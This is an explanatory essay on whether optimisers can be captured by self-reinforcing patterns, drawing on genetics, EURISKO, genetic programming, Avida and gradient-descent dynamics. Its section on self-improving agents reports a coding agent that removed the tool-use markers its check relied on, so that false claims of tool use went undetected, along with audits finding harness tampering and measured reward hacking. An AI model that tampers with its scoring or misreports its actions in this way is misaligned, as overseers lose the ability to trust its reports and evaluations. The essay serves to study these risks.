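In 2022, Elmore wrote a comparison of meiotic drive and neural network training, and published it in 2025. Natural selection and gradient descent both improve something through many small changes. Gradient descent estimates which direction is best, whereas in natural selection some variants simply leave more copies than others.

Elmore uses cancer as the biological parallel for the planner that protects its goal from training, since in cancer a line of cells escapes the body's limits and evades the immune system. The comparison is loose because cancer cells, unlike the planner, don't foresee anything. Elmore gives a separate biological parallel for the circuits that merely resist change.

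The mindless circuits resemble meiotic drive. Elmore expects them mostly where a circuit is shielded from updates, either because training doesn't reach every part of the network or because changing the circuit would increase the loss. Such circuits might develop more elaborate ways to resist updates, even using parts of the network that can plan.

The genetic evidence supports only some of this. It shows that a pattern can exploit a search without planning, and that selection can then make the pattern better at exploiting the search. But a driver spreads because the sampling step copies it more often than its rivals, which is what a $k$ above one half means, whereas a circuit that survives an update is still only one circuit. The circuit resembles a driver that has already taken over and that no fair variant can replace. Elmore doesn't explain what would correspond to the driver's earlier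 spread.

Resistance to change isn't enough to make a circuit a daemon either. A circuit that persists only because every small change to it increases the loss may be an ordinary local minimum, like the baker's yeast loaf. Elmore also finds no direct equivalent of recombination in gradient descent, so a daemon circuit, if one arose, might not face one of the main defences that genomes have against drivers.

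## Have computer programs captured the search that made them?

Researchers can rerun a computer search with one rule changed, which they can't do with the evolution of the house mouse. They have reported several cases in which what was being searched for could influence the search. The oldest involves a rule in a discovery program from the early 1980s, and the newest involve AI agents that rewrite their own code. The best evidence for a daemon comes from simulated organisms that pass on their own mutation rates.

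### A rule that credited itself

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, war games and chip design. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It stored them in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so one heuristic could modify another or create a new one. Each heuristic had a score called "Worth", with a maximum of 999.

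In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes how the program usually dealt with a bad rule. A heuristic called H12 had worked well, so EURISKO tried to generalise it by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often than H12's, but it was never actually relevant. EURISKO detected this, deleted the new version and wrote several rules to prevent the same mistake.

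This correction depended on accurate records, and a rule called H59 falsified them. H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, and its Worth quickly rose to nearly 999. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what the rule was doing to earn such a high value. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

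The team found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code and so could have reached any safeguard too. The team eventually moved a small part of the program into a protected "meta-level" that the rest couldn't change. In doing so, they abandoned part of the original plan, in which EURISKO would improve even the code that controlled it, but Lenat reports that its attempts to do this had always produced bugs.

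Another rule had the opposite effect on itself. It recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had created, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO eliminated. Rules that raise their own standing tend to outlast rules that lower it, but this is a much weaker kind of selection than a contest between rival ways of steering a search.

H59 is a daemon even if, as Kokotajlo suspected, it had no serious rivals. The evidence for a secondary optimiser is weak, because Lenat describes no competitor that used the same trick. The phrase "this generic type of finessing" may refer to other cases, or only to the team's failed attempts to stop this one. Lenat gives no figures for how much computing time H59 took from better rules, so the harm to the search is plausible but unmeasured.

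### Useless code that protects useful code

Genetic programming searches for computer programs by imitating evolution. It starts with a population of random programs, scores them on a task and copies the better ones. It also combines programs by crossover, which replaces a piece of one program with a piece of another. Typically within a hundred generations, the programs fill up with code that has no effect, such as a long calculation whose result is multiplied by zero. Researchers call this growth bloat and the useless pieces introns, after stretches of DNA that cells cut out before making a protein. Bloat can halt the search by making the programs too large.

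In 1995 Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf proposed that introns spread because they protect the useful code around them. Crossover cuts a program at a random place. A cut in useful code often ruins the program, while a cut in an intron does no harm. If a program makes up a share $P$ of the population, its share in the next generation is roughly

$$P' \approx P\,\frac{f}{\bar f}\left(1 - p_c\,p_d\,\frac{C_e}{C_a}\right)$$

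where $f$ is the program's score and $\bar f$ the population's average. The chance that a program undergoes crossover is $p_c$, and the chance that a cut in useful code makes the program worse is $p_d$. $C_e$ is the length of the useful code and $C_a$ the total length.

Suppose that $p_c$ is 0.8, $p_d$ is 0.75 and the useful code is 20 instructions long. Without introns, the bracket is 0.4, so 40% of the copies escape damage. With 20 useless instructions added, 70% escape. The padded program therefore spreads faster than an unpadded one that scores 50% better, since 1.5 × 0.4 is 0.6, which is less than 0.7. With 180 useless instructions, 94% of the copies escape.

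The formula also rewards shorter useful code, which may help a program work on new data. In a follow-up, *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*, Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1996) studied introns that the designer builds into the programs. These introns influence where crossover is likely to cut but do nothing when the program runs.

Others have explained bloat differently. Terence Soule pointed to a bias in what crossover removes. Many programs in this field are branching trees, and a small piece near the tips is more likely to be useless than a large one. Surviving offspring have therefore usually lost a small piece, but the piece they gained can be any size, so programs grow. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued that there are many more long programs than short ones that do the same thing. Once improvements become rare, the search drifts among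 programs with equal scores, most of which are long.

Langdon and Poli evolved programs that steer a simulated ant along a trail of food, with and without selection for good scores. Selection caused the programs to grow, so crossover alone can't explain the growth. This result fits all three explanations, since each relies on selection to remove damaged offspring.

Sean Luke's experiment in 2000 was a harder test of Nordin and Banzhaf's explanation. Luke stopped one important kind of intron from propagating: code that could be replaced with anything without changing the program's result. If such code caused the growth, the programs should have grown more slowly, but they grew faster. Luke concluded that introns were a symptom of growth, not its cause.

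In 2003 Markus Brameier and Banzhaf removed crossover and changed programs by the smallest possible steps, such as adding or deleting one instruction, but bloat still occurred. An added instruction is the same size as a deleted one, so Soule's bias can't explain this. The main cause was changes that left the score the same, as Langdon and Poli's explanation predicts. Protection could still have contributed, because a random change to a padded program is also less likely to hit useful code. Allowing these neutral changes also helped the search solve two classification problems.

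Bloat is therefore only partly a daemon. Insofar as introns protect a program, they change what crossover produces in a way that preserves the introns, and programs with more protection compete against programs with less. But much of the growth seems to be drift towards long programs because there are more of them, which happens without anything steering the search. It is also unclear how much the protective introns harm the search, since they slow everything down but also keep good code intact.

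### Mutation rates that evolve too low

A search moves some distance at each step, and in evolution the mutation rate partly determines how far. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, but a population can't improve without mutations, so some intermediate rate gives the fastest progress in the long run. Organisms inherit the machinery that copies and repairs their DNA, so the mutation rate can itself evolve.

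Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested whether evolution finds the best mutation rate. They used Avida, a program in which 3,600 digital organisms copy themselves and compete for space. Unlike the random soups, Avida starts with a working self-copier. Each organism was a string of 100 instructions, and its speed doubled for each of certain logical operations it could perform.

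The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, running 50 populations at each rate for about 15,000 generations. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per organism per generation. They then let each organism pass its own mutation rate to its offspring, with small random changes.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness (power of 10) | Doublings of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value, 4.6 | 14.45 | 48 |
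| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 | 15 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 | 4 |

In both cases, the rates that evolved were far below the best value. Rates that started at 10 fell past the best value, while those that started at 0.001 rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of it.

This happens because a low mutation rate gives an immediate advantage. At 4.6 mutations per generation, fewer than one offspring in 100 is an exact copy of its parent, and many of the others are worse. Clune and colleagues competed organisms with the best long-term rate against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs, although they could never improve again. Organisms with rates of 1 and 2.2 also won every time, within 800 generations.

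To find out when this happens, the researchers built simpler landscapes with two peaks and varied the width of the valley between them. The mutation rate evolved to nearly the best value when there was no valley or a narrow one, but fell far below that value when the valley was wide. A lineage with a high mutation rate wins if it finds the better peak soon enough, but crossing a wide valley takes longer.

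Another experiment removed the wait for a lineage to cross the valley. It compared a rate of 0.24, the best for a landscape with a wide valley, with a rate of 0.06. When both lineages started on the lower peak, the 0.06 lineage took over in 24 of 250 trials. When one organism with the 0.24 rate started on the higher peak, the lower rate never took over. Although 24 in 250 is a small share, the environment changed every 300 generations, and the population had to cross the valley again after each change, which gave the lower rate another chance to take over.

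Clune and colleagues call the fall in mutation rate "self-reinforcing". Fewer mutations mean a longer wait for a better variant, which gives organisms with an even lower rate more time to take over. The search can then no longer reach the variants that would favour a higher rate.

A low mutation rate is therefore a daemon in this setting, and there is also a secondary optimiser. Different rates compete, the winners change what the population can sample next, and the long-term harm is huge. Unlike in meiotic drive, the winners really do leave more healthy offspring in the short run. They spread because of a flaw in natural selection, which favours short-term reproductive success regardless of later harm.

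The loop doesn't always run in this direction. *Mutation Rate Evolution* argues for a bias towards ever higher rates. An organism that mutates a lot sometimes gains a beneficial mutation, and its high mutation rate then spreads along with that mutation. The benefit of a lower rate comes more slowly, as the lineage gradually loses its harmful mutations. Clune and colleagues reply that a similar prediction seems to assume a smooth landscape, where beneficial mutations are easy to find. Their reply fits their own results, but it also means one can't predict the loop's direction without knowing the landscape.

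Their main result held under many changes to the set-up, including different ancestors, different tasks and a mutation rate that was more likely to rise than to fall. It may also explain why engineers who use evolution to design things found that letting the mutation rate adjust itself worked on toy problems but often failed on harder ones. The researchers expect a high fixed rate to do better on those harder problems.

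### Learning rates that shrink too soon

Gradient descent involves the same choice, because someone has to set its step size, or learning rate. Engineers would like a program to set it. The program could try a learning rate, measure how much the loss falls and adjust the rate accordingly. A full training run for every adjustment would take far too long, so the program measures the loss over only a short stretch of training.

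Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that such tuners make the steps much too small. The training process is like a ball moving through a long valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point. Random errors in the slope estimates knock the ball from side to side. Small steps reduce this bouncing at once, so the loss falls, but they also slow the ball's progress along the floor.

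A simple example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{200}y^2$$

where $x$ is the distance from the middle of the valley and $y$ the distance left to travel along it. The ball starts at $x = 1$ and $y = 10$, and only the estimates of the slope in $x$ have errors, typically of size 1.

| Step size | Average loss after 10 steps | Average loss after 500 steps |
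|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 1, then 0.1 for the last 30 steps | 0.91 | 0.03 |

A tuner that judged by the first ten steps would choose the small steps and end up with a loss about eight times as high.

Wu and colleagues studied a larger version with 1,000 directions. They optimised one schedule of step sizes for the loss after 250 steps, and it reached a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which always picked the best size for the next step, reached 63.86. That was worse than the best fixed setting, which reached 42.19.

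They found the same thing in a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They tuned one schedule to minimise the loss after 100 steps and another to minimise it after 20,000. When they trained the network for 20,000 steps with each, the final training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the first schedule as with the second. In another experiment, a tuner that looked five steps ahead adjusted the learning rate during training and soon made it tiny, whatever the starting value.

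The trouble comes from combining noise and uneven curvature with a tuner that doesn't look far enough ahead. Small steps reduce the bouncing, which leaves less error for the next step to correct, so the best next step is smaller still. This feedback isn't the problem, because Wu and colleagues proved that when the valley curves equally in all directions, choosing each step greedily (in gradient descent without momentum) gives the best possible schedule, even though the steps shrink in the same way. Greedy choices are also best when there is no noise.

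So the tiny learning rate is better described as a dead end than as a daemon. Because of how it measures success, the tuner would choose small steps at any point in the run, even if earlier small steps had no influence on the choice. The run also has only one learning rate at a time, whereas Avida had thousands of organisms with different mutation rates. The two cases look alike because both searches reward quick gains, but the researchers found rival settings displacing one another only in Avida.

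### AI agents that rewrite agents

Language models have revived Lenat's plan for a program that improves itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and ordinary code that determines how the agent uses the model and which tools it has. The system picks an agent from an archive, and the agent proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

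After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agents' scores also stayed higher when the researchers switched to other language models, which means much of the improvement was real.

The same paper describes an agent that cheated. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and the researchers asked the system to evolve agents that would stop this. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 with an automatic check, which relied on markers that the agent's code added whenever it used a tool. One agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the false reports continued and the check could no longer detect them.

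The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. The agents cheated more often when the code wasn't hidden.

The cheating agent resembles H59, but the evidence doesn't show that it captured the search. Agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents, so a false score could have given the cheating agent more descendants, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that its descendants took over. The system also made an agent less likely to be picked again as it had more offspring, which would slow any takeover. And the agents couldn't edit the code that chose the parents, while EURISKO originally had no such limit.

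Some successors give agents more influence. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the procedure that produces the next generation. This worked in areas other than programming. For example, agents predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper improved from 0% to 71%, although part of the early gain came only from learning to answer in the right format. The improved procedure still helped when the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading mathematical proofs. Changes to the procedure can therefore persist and shape later changes, as a daemon would have to. However, the tests stayed fixed, and so did the way parents were chosen in the main experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the more open-ended such systems become, the harder it is to make sure that they keep improving and don't degenerate.

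Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to check the published records of these systems for changes that undermined the running, scoring or record-keeping of the search. The model flagged at least one such change in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 74% of Hyperagents' rounds. The best agents at the end had inherited an average of 3.5 and 5.2 flagged changes respectively, some from the first ten rounds.

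These figures are weaker evidence for daemons than they seem. In tests on changes with known answers, the auditor caught 75% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a round contained ten harmless changes, each with the same 6.3% chance of being flagged, the auditor would flag at least one of them about 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues also define tampering without asking whether it benefited the agent, so the count includes mislabelled and incomplete records that may have given it no advantage.

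Third, the inherited changes may have come along with useful ones. The auditor flagged 1.18 changes per round in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so an agent with only three ancestors' worth of changes would be expected to carry about 3.5 flagged ones even if they had no effect on selection. Showing that tampering helps agents win would require comparing how often flagged and harmless changes survive. The audit does show that bad changes can last for dozens of rounds.

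But there is also evidence that selecting for higher scores doesn't have to increase cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking, getting a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, in 38 cases of writing fast low-level code. This kind of task hadn't been used to select the agents. The original agent cheated in 55% of the cases, a descendant in 39% and a later descendant in 32%. An agent designed by people cheated in 39%. The selection process hadn't measured cheating, so the decline was a side effect, and the experiment didn't identify which changes caused it. With so few cases, the exact percentages are uncertain.

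Researchers are now changing the scoring as well as the agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors listed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), scores an agent by how well its descendants do. This might filter out a trick that works only once, but not one that descendants inherit, because it would inflate their scores too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) goes further and lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, which would give a daemon much more to exploit. To limit this, the system checks each new evaluator against correct answers from outside the loop before using it.

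Zhang and colleagues had suggested giving the Darwin Gödel Machine a similar part, which the agents can't modify and which can evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat's team had arrived at much the same remedy more than 40 years earlier.

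## Can a daemon form when a neural network is trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent is harder to exploit than evolution because it adjusts every part of a network separately. This matters most when the training data are fixed, so the network can't affect which examples it gets next. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that under these conditions a harmful part is very unlikely to form or last. His argument is strong against parts that raise the loss, but weaker against patterns that lower the loss at every step while leading the search away from a better solution.

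### Why a harmful part should not last

Suppose one part of a network makes the output worse, and the size of its effect is the product of three weights: one on its input, one inside it, and one on its output. Gradient descent shrinks all three in the same step. If each falls from 1 to 0.9, the effect falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. No weight can protect another, because they are all shrinking. At the same time, the rest of the network changes in ways that reduce the part's influence.

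Gradient descent also adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it weakens any part of the network that raises the loss even slightly. A part can't make up for harm now with a benefit later, because gradient descent responds only to the slope of the loss at the current weights.

Millidge puts evolution in a class of weaker searches, which accept any change that improves the overall result. In the baker's recipe, extra water helped sales more than extra salt hurt them, so a baker who tried both together would keep both. Gradient descent would add water but remove salt. Evolution selects changes together, as that baker does, because an animal reproduces or fails to reproduce as a whole.

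Millidge puts the second law of thermodynamics in the weaker class too, because it requires disorder to increase in a whole system but not in each part. If this is right, Wentworth's chemical and genetic examples both come from searches that are much easier to exploit than gradient descent.

### Gaps in the argument

Real training differs from this ideal. Engineers often cap the size of updates (gradient clipping), which slows the largest corrections. They average the slopes over a batch of examples, so benefits on some examples can cancel out harm on others. In very flat regions the slopes are tiny, so gradient descent could take a whole training run to remove a part. Some networks contain points that block updates altogether. Millidge thought engineers could spot most of these problems from outside, but would struggle to detect effects that cancel within a batch.

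The claim about memory also holds only for plain gradient descent. Engineers usually train large networks with variants such as Adam, which keep running averages of past slopes.

A trained planner that tried to influence its own training would have to rely on gaps like these. Millidge's argument is mainly about that case and applies less well to patterns that don't plan. DaemonicSigil's ball also moved along all its coordinates at once, in the steepest direction and without memory, and the ripples still captured it. Strengthening the ripples lowered the loss, so gradient descent didn't flatten them. Millidge's argument therefore rules out parts that small changes would remove, but not a pattern that every small change supports, even if a much better network exists elsewhere.

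### How a head start becomes permanent

Ordinary training does contain self-reinforcing loops. Suppose that a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands on grass. It could use the animal's shape or the green background. A chain of weights that leads from one of these features to the answer is a route. In the simplest case a route consists of two equal weights, and its strength $u$ is their product. If $s$ is the strength that gives the right answer and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-u)^2$, gradient descent with very small steps changes the strength at the rate

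$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived this equation in 2013 for networks whose layers only multiply and add. It describes a loop because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a stronger route learns faster. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, and stops when $u$ reaches $s$.

If every photograph contains both features, the two routes share the error that remains:

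$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 2u_1(s-u_1-u_2), \qquad \frac{du_2}{dt} = 2u_2(s-u_1-u_2)$$

At any moment, both routes are growing by the same percentage, so the ratio between their strengths stays the same. With $s = 1$ and starting strengths of 0.01 and 0.001, that ratio is 10 to 1, and the routes stop growing at about 0.91 and 0.09. The ratio was set by chance, since networks begin with random weights, and it is now permanent because all the slopes are zero once the error is zero.

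The effect depends on how many weights each route has. The same calculation gives these results for shorter and longer routes:

| Weights in each route | Final strength, starting at 0.01 | Final strength, starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

With one weight per route, there is no feedback loop, and both routes grow by the same amount, so the head start hardly matters. With three weights per route, the stronger route grows by a larger percentage as well as a larger amount, and it ends up with almost all of the total strength.

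The winning route is like a daemon in one respect, because its strength steers the search towards making it stronger still. But it doesn't work against the objective. The loss falls to zero, and any other division of the work between the two routes would give the same loss.

A head start can still cause harm outside the training data. If the grass route had it, a cow on a beach gets only 0.09 of the strength that the right answer needs. This is mostly the fault of the training photographs, which gave gradient descent no reason to prefer shape to grass. The head start lasts only while relying on grass causes no error in training. If one photograph in ten showed a cow without grass, the error on those photographs would keep the shape route growing, at roughly a tenth of the speed, until it could produce the right answer alone.

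### Features that starve

Researchers have seen the same competition in less simplified networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for it. The paper proves that when every example in a class has one feature and only some have a second, learning the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

This happens because examples the network already gets right contribute little to the slope. With the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, an example's contribution is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer. This factor is 0.5 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.007, or about 70 times smaller, when $p$ is 99.3%. Gradient descent then has very little slope to follow towards any feature the network hasn't yet learned.

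*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a network of 500 hidden units trained to sort points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although the curved boundary arguably fitted the structure of the data better. Training for longer, switching to the Adam optimiser, changing the network design and applying several standard methods for preventing overfitting all failed to change this.

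This is good evidence that a feature with an early lead can shut out another in ordinary training. However, the network in the example had already reached a negligible loss, so the shut-out feature could barely have improved the objective.

### High walls without a daemon

In Wentworth's fable, the ball ends up in a nearly level, twisting channel between high walls. Researchers who study language model training have arrived at a similar picture for other reasons. *Through the River* (2025) describes a "river-valley" landscape, which is like the steep-sided valley that Wu and colleagues used to study learning rates, but with a winding floor. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5 million (4%) of the 124 million directions in a small version of the language model GPT-2 are steep.

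Such a landscape doesn't need a daemon to explain it. One example in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) is

$$L = (x_2 - \sin x_1)^2 - \alpha x_1$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, the floor follows a sine curve and drops steadily as $x_1$ increases. A ball on it winds from side to side between high walls but can roll downhill forever, and there is nothing better beyond them.

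The same paper reports a proof by Wen and colleagues that, in a simple artificial language, words that are easy to predict from the previous word produce flat directions in the landscape and words that are hard to predict produce steep ones. For example, "Angeles" is a fairly safe guess after "Los", but almost anything can follow "the". If this also holds for real language, the text itself accounts for many of the walls, without any need for selection among them.

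### Do the walls get steeper?

The fable also requires the walls to grow as the ball rolls. Researchers can test something close to this by measuring sharpness, the curvature of the landscape in the direction where it curves most. In a valley with the cross-section $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $S$ is the sharpness, each step of gradient descent multiplies the ball's displacement from the middle by $1-\eta S$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The bounces grow if the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. At a sharpness of 190, the factor is −0.9, so the ball crosses to the other side at every step but gets closer to the middle. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the bounces are more than 100 times as wide.

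In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image-recognition network with this step size. The sharpness rose and reached 200 at about step 2,900. The bounces then widened, and the loss began to rise. But training recovered, because the sharpness soon dropped below 200 and the bounces shrank again. For the rest of the run, the sharpness stayed close to 200, while the loss fluctuated in the short term and fell in the long term.

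So the walls did get steeper, up to a limit. The bouncing itself enforces the limit. Averaged over many bounces, the slope that the ball follows is approximately

$$\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from the middle of the valley. The second term pushes the ball towards places with lower sharpness, and it becomes four times as strong when the bounces become twice as wide. DaemonicSigil's model also has a sideways push that grows with a square, but there the push carries the ball towards higher ripples. Here it carries the ball away from steeper walls, so the feedback is negative.

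This also qualifies Millidge's claim that gradient descent responds only to the immediate slope. Each step depends only on that slope, but over many steps of finite length the ball also responds to curvature.

In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) describe a similar limit for Adam and other common variants of gradient descent, each of which has its own threshold.

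The limit on sharpness doesn't remove the walls, though. Sharpness measures curvature, not height, so a wall that rises gradually can be very high. Halving the step size also doubles the sharpness allowed. The limit can even obstruct the search, because on average the ball moves as if it couldn't enter any region with a sharpness above $2/\eta$. Lower ground beyond such a region may be out of reach until someone reduces the step size. The step size creates this obstacle, and no pattern in the network has to maintain it.

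Nobody has yet explained why sharpness rises, but the two-weight route shows one possible cause. Its curvature in the direction where both weights grow together is $3u - s$. With $s = 1$, this rises from about −1 to 2 as the route reaches full strength, so learning can make a valley steeper without any competition between walls. It is uncertain whether this accounts for much of the rise in real networks.

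The threshold also gives an idea of how long a misplaced weight could last in a very flat region. In a direction with a millionth of the maximum curvature, a weight covers two millionths of the remaining distance at each step, so it needs about 350,000 steps to get halfway. It could stay misplaced for an entire run, but it would add very little to the loss because the region is so flat.

### Language models start steep

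Sharpness doesn't always rise. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained language models with 93 million and 170 million weights and found that sharpness jumped after the first update, then fell steeply early in training. This helps explain why engineers start such runs with small steps and lengthen them gradually.

Later in training, random errors in the slope estimates had more influence. Small batches give noisier estimates, and they led to wider basins. Large batches led to deeper ones. In a simplified model, the share of time that training spends in a given basin is proportional to

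$$\frac{e^{-L/\tau}}{\sqrt{\det H}}$$

where $L$ is the loss at the bottom, $\det H$ measures how narrow the basin is, and $\tau$ is the amount of noise, which increases with the step size and decreases with the batch size. Suppose that one basin has a loss 0.02 lower than another but curves four times as strongly in each of ten directions. Its narrowness then counts against it by a factor of 1,024. If $\tau$ is 0.01, training favours the wide basin by about 140 to 1. If $\tau$ is 0.002, it favours the deep one by about 20 to 1.

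The formula describes where training ends up if it has time to move freely between basins. A daemon would prevent that movement, so the formula can't show that the right amount of noise frees a search from any trap.

### Can a narrowing valley trap the search?

Liu and colleagues describe a way in which walls can hold back a ball that is on the right route. Their model has a valley with the loss

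$$\ell(x,y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(y)x^2$$

where $y$ is the position along the floor, $c(y)$ the height of the floor and $a(y)$ the steepness of the walls. If the valley narrows further down, a bouncing ball gets an average push back towards the wider part. For plain gradient descent with noise of size $\sigma_g$, this push is

$$F = -\frac{\eta\sigma_g^2}{4}\,\frac{a'(y)}{a(y)}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $\sigma_g = 1$ and walls that become twice as steep with each unit of distance, the push is about 0.017. If the floor slopes down less steeply than that, the ball stops even though the way ahead is open.

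Such a trap would make the search worse at its task, but it isn't a daemon. The ball stops because bouncing pushes it away from the steeper walls, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would pull it towards them. Reducing the step size also weakens this push.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 with three different step sizes and compared the runs once their step sizes had added up to the same total. Larger steps bounce more widely, so runs with larger steps should have fallen clearly behind if the valley narrowed a lot. The loss was nearly the same in all the runs, with the smallest steps doing slightly better, which suggests that the valley was narrowing only a little. The experiment covered only an early stage of training, and the researchers note that the push could be stronger later, when the walls may be steeper.

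Zhou and colleagues similarly found that the loss a run eventually reached didn't depend on its route. They increased the batch size at different points in different runs, and the loss curves eventually came together regardless of when they made the change. Their theory doesn't fully explain this.

Both results count against strong lock-in by chance, which should leave some runs stuck at a higher loss than others. They are only weak evidence against daemons in general, because runs with the same loss can still rely on different features, as with the two routes to recognising a cow. A daemon that captured every run would also leave no difference between the runs to detect.

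### Pope's case: dimensions and brains

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope gives two reasons for doubting that daemons are a problem in deep learning. The first is that networks with many weights are known for avoiding local minima. A point where the slope is zero is a local minimum only if the landscape curves up in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, about one such point in 131,000 would be a local minimum in 17 dimensions, and practically none would be in 1,000. Real landscapes are less random, but the calculation shows why extra dimensions help.

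The argument works well against pits, but the ball in Wentworth's fable never falls into one. It keeps rolling down a channel, too slowly to get anywhere. Extra dimensions provide more ways round a wall and also more patterns that could become walls. The run of DaemonicSigil's model with 1,000 side coordinates can't show which effect is larger.

Another finding that Pope cites, for a different purpose, makes the number of weights look less relevant. Researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. If ordinary training also makes most of its progress in a few dozen directions, it may be closer to the toy model's 17 dimensions than the size of the network suggests. The other directions still exist, though, and could provide a way round.

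Pope also mentions that researchers can join parts of networks from separate training runs and get a working network. So random differences between similar runs don't seem to produce completely different networks. But similar results don't rule out lock-in, because a feature that is easier to learn, or more common, would become dominant in nearly every run.

The second reason is that if deep learning produced daemons, the brain probably would too. Preventing them in AI might then be disastrous, because they could be an important part of how people form their values. Pope adds that this would sound much less strange if Wentworth had called them "attractors".

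One commenter replied that brains and societies obviously have such patterns, but that they are probably harmful, more like "cognitive cancer" than a source of values. The commenter's examples included self-perpetuating stories that people tell themselves. Pope accepted that a system which learns as it acts can develop self-reinforcing loops, but argued that these depend on its influence over the data it collects. Pope thought a language model that learns to predict a fixed body of text was better compared to the visual cortex than to the parts of the brain that make decisions.

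The comparison with the brain doesn't settle much, because neither side offered measurements. Pope is right to separate fixed data from data that the learner influences, since a person who avoids certain situations can't learn from them. But not all the loops depend on such influence. The two routes to recognising a cow reinforce themselves even though the photographs never change, but they don't conflict with the objective.

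### Does dropout do the work of recombination?

Recombination breaks up drivers in genomes, and Elmore found no direct equivalent in gradient descent. niplav, the commenter who had compared Elmore's stubborn circuits to daemons, suggested dropout. This training method switches off random units in a network at each step, so that the network learns not to rely on any particular one. niplav thought dropout would alter some parts of a stubborn circuit and leave others untouched, making it hard for the parts to work together.

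If a circuit needs ten units at once and dropout switches off a tenth of all units at each step, the complete circuit is available in only 35% of steps (0.9¹⁰). This effect of dropout resembles one effect of recombination, which favours genes that work well with almost any partners.

But dropout separates units only temporarily. Recombination can put a poison gene on a chromosome without its antidote, and offspring inherit that separation. A unit that dropout has switched off comes back at a later step with its connections to its old partners intact. As niplav pointed out, dropout also favours redundancy. If the circuit has two copies of each of its ten units and needs only one of each pair, it is available in 90% of steps. A daemon that survived dropout might therefore be harder to remove than one that formed without it.

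niplav also mentioned that researchers can swap a network's layers without much effect on its performance. Doing this regularly during training would rearrange the parts more as recombination does, but niplav didn't know of anyone who used it as a training method. Elmore wondered whether the training task might itself play a similar role, as a template against which training checks each part, but couldn't make the analogy work.

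The only direct evidence on dropout concerns the milder kind of lock-in. *Gradient Starvation* tested dropout along with other standard methods, and the network still ignored the second coordinate. This would be expected if many units carry the winning feature, because when dropout switches some of them off, enough remain to give the right answer.

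## Does it become easier when a model generates its own training data?

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and strengthens those that scored well, so the model's behaviour affects its later training data. A driving gene has a similar influence on evolution, because it helps to determine which genes selection acts on next. A network that learns to recognise cows from a fixed set of photographs can't change its data in this way. If a chess program trained on-policy comes to prefer one opening, most of its next games start with that opening, and it learns little about the others.

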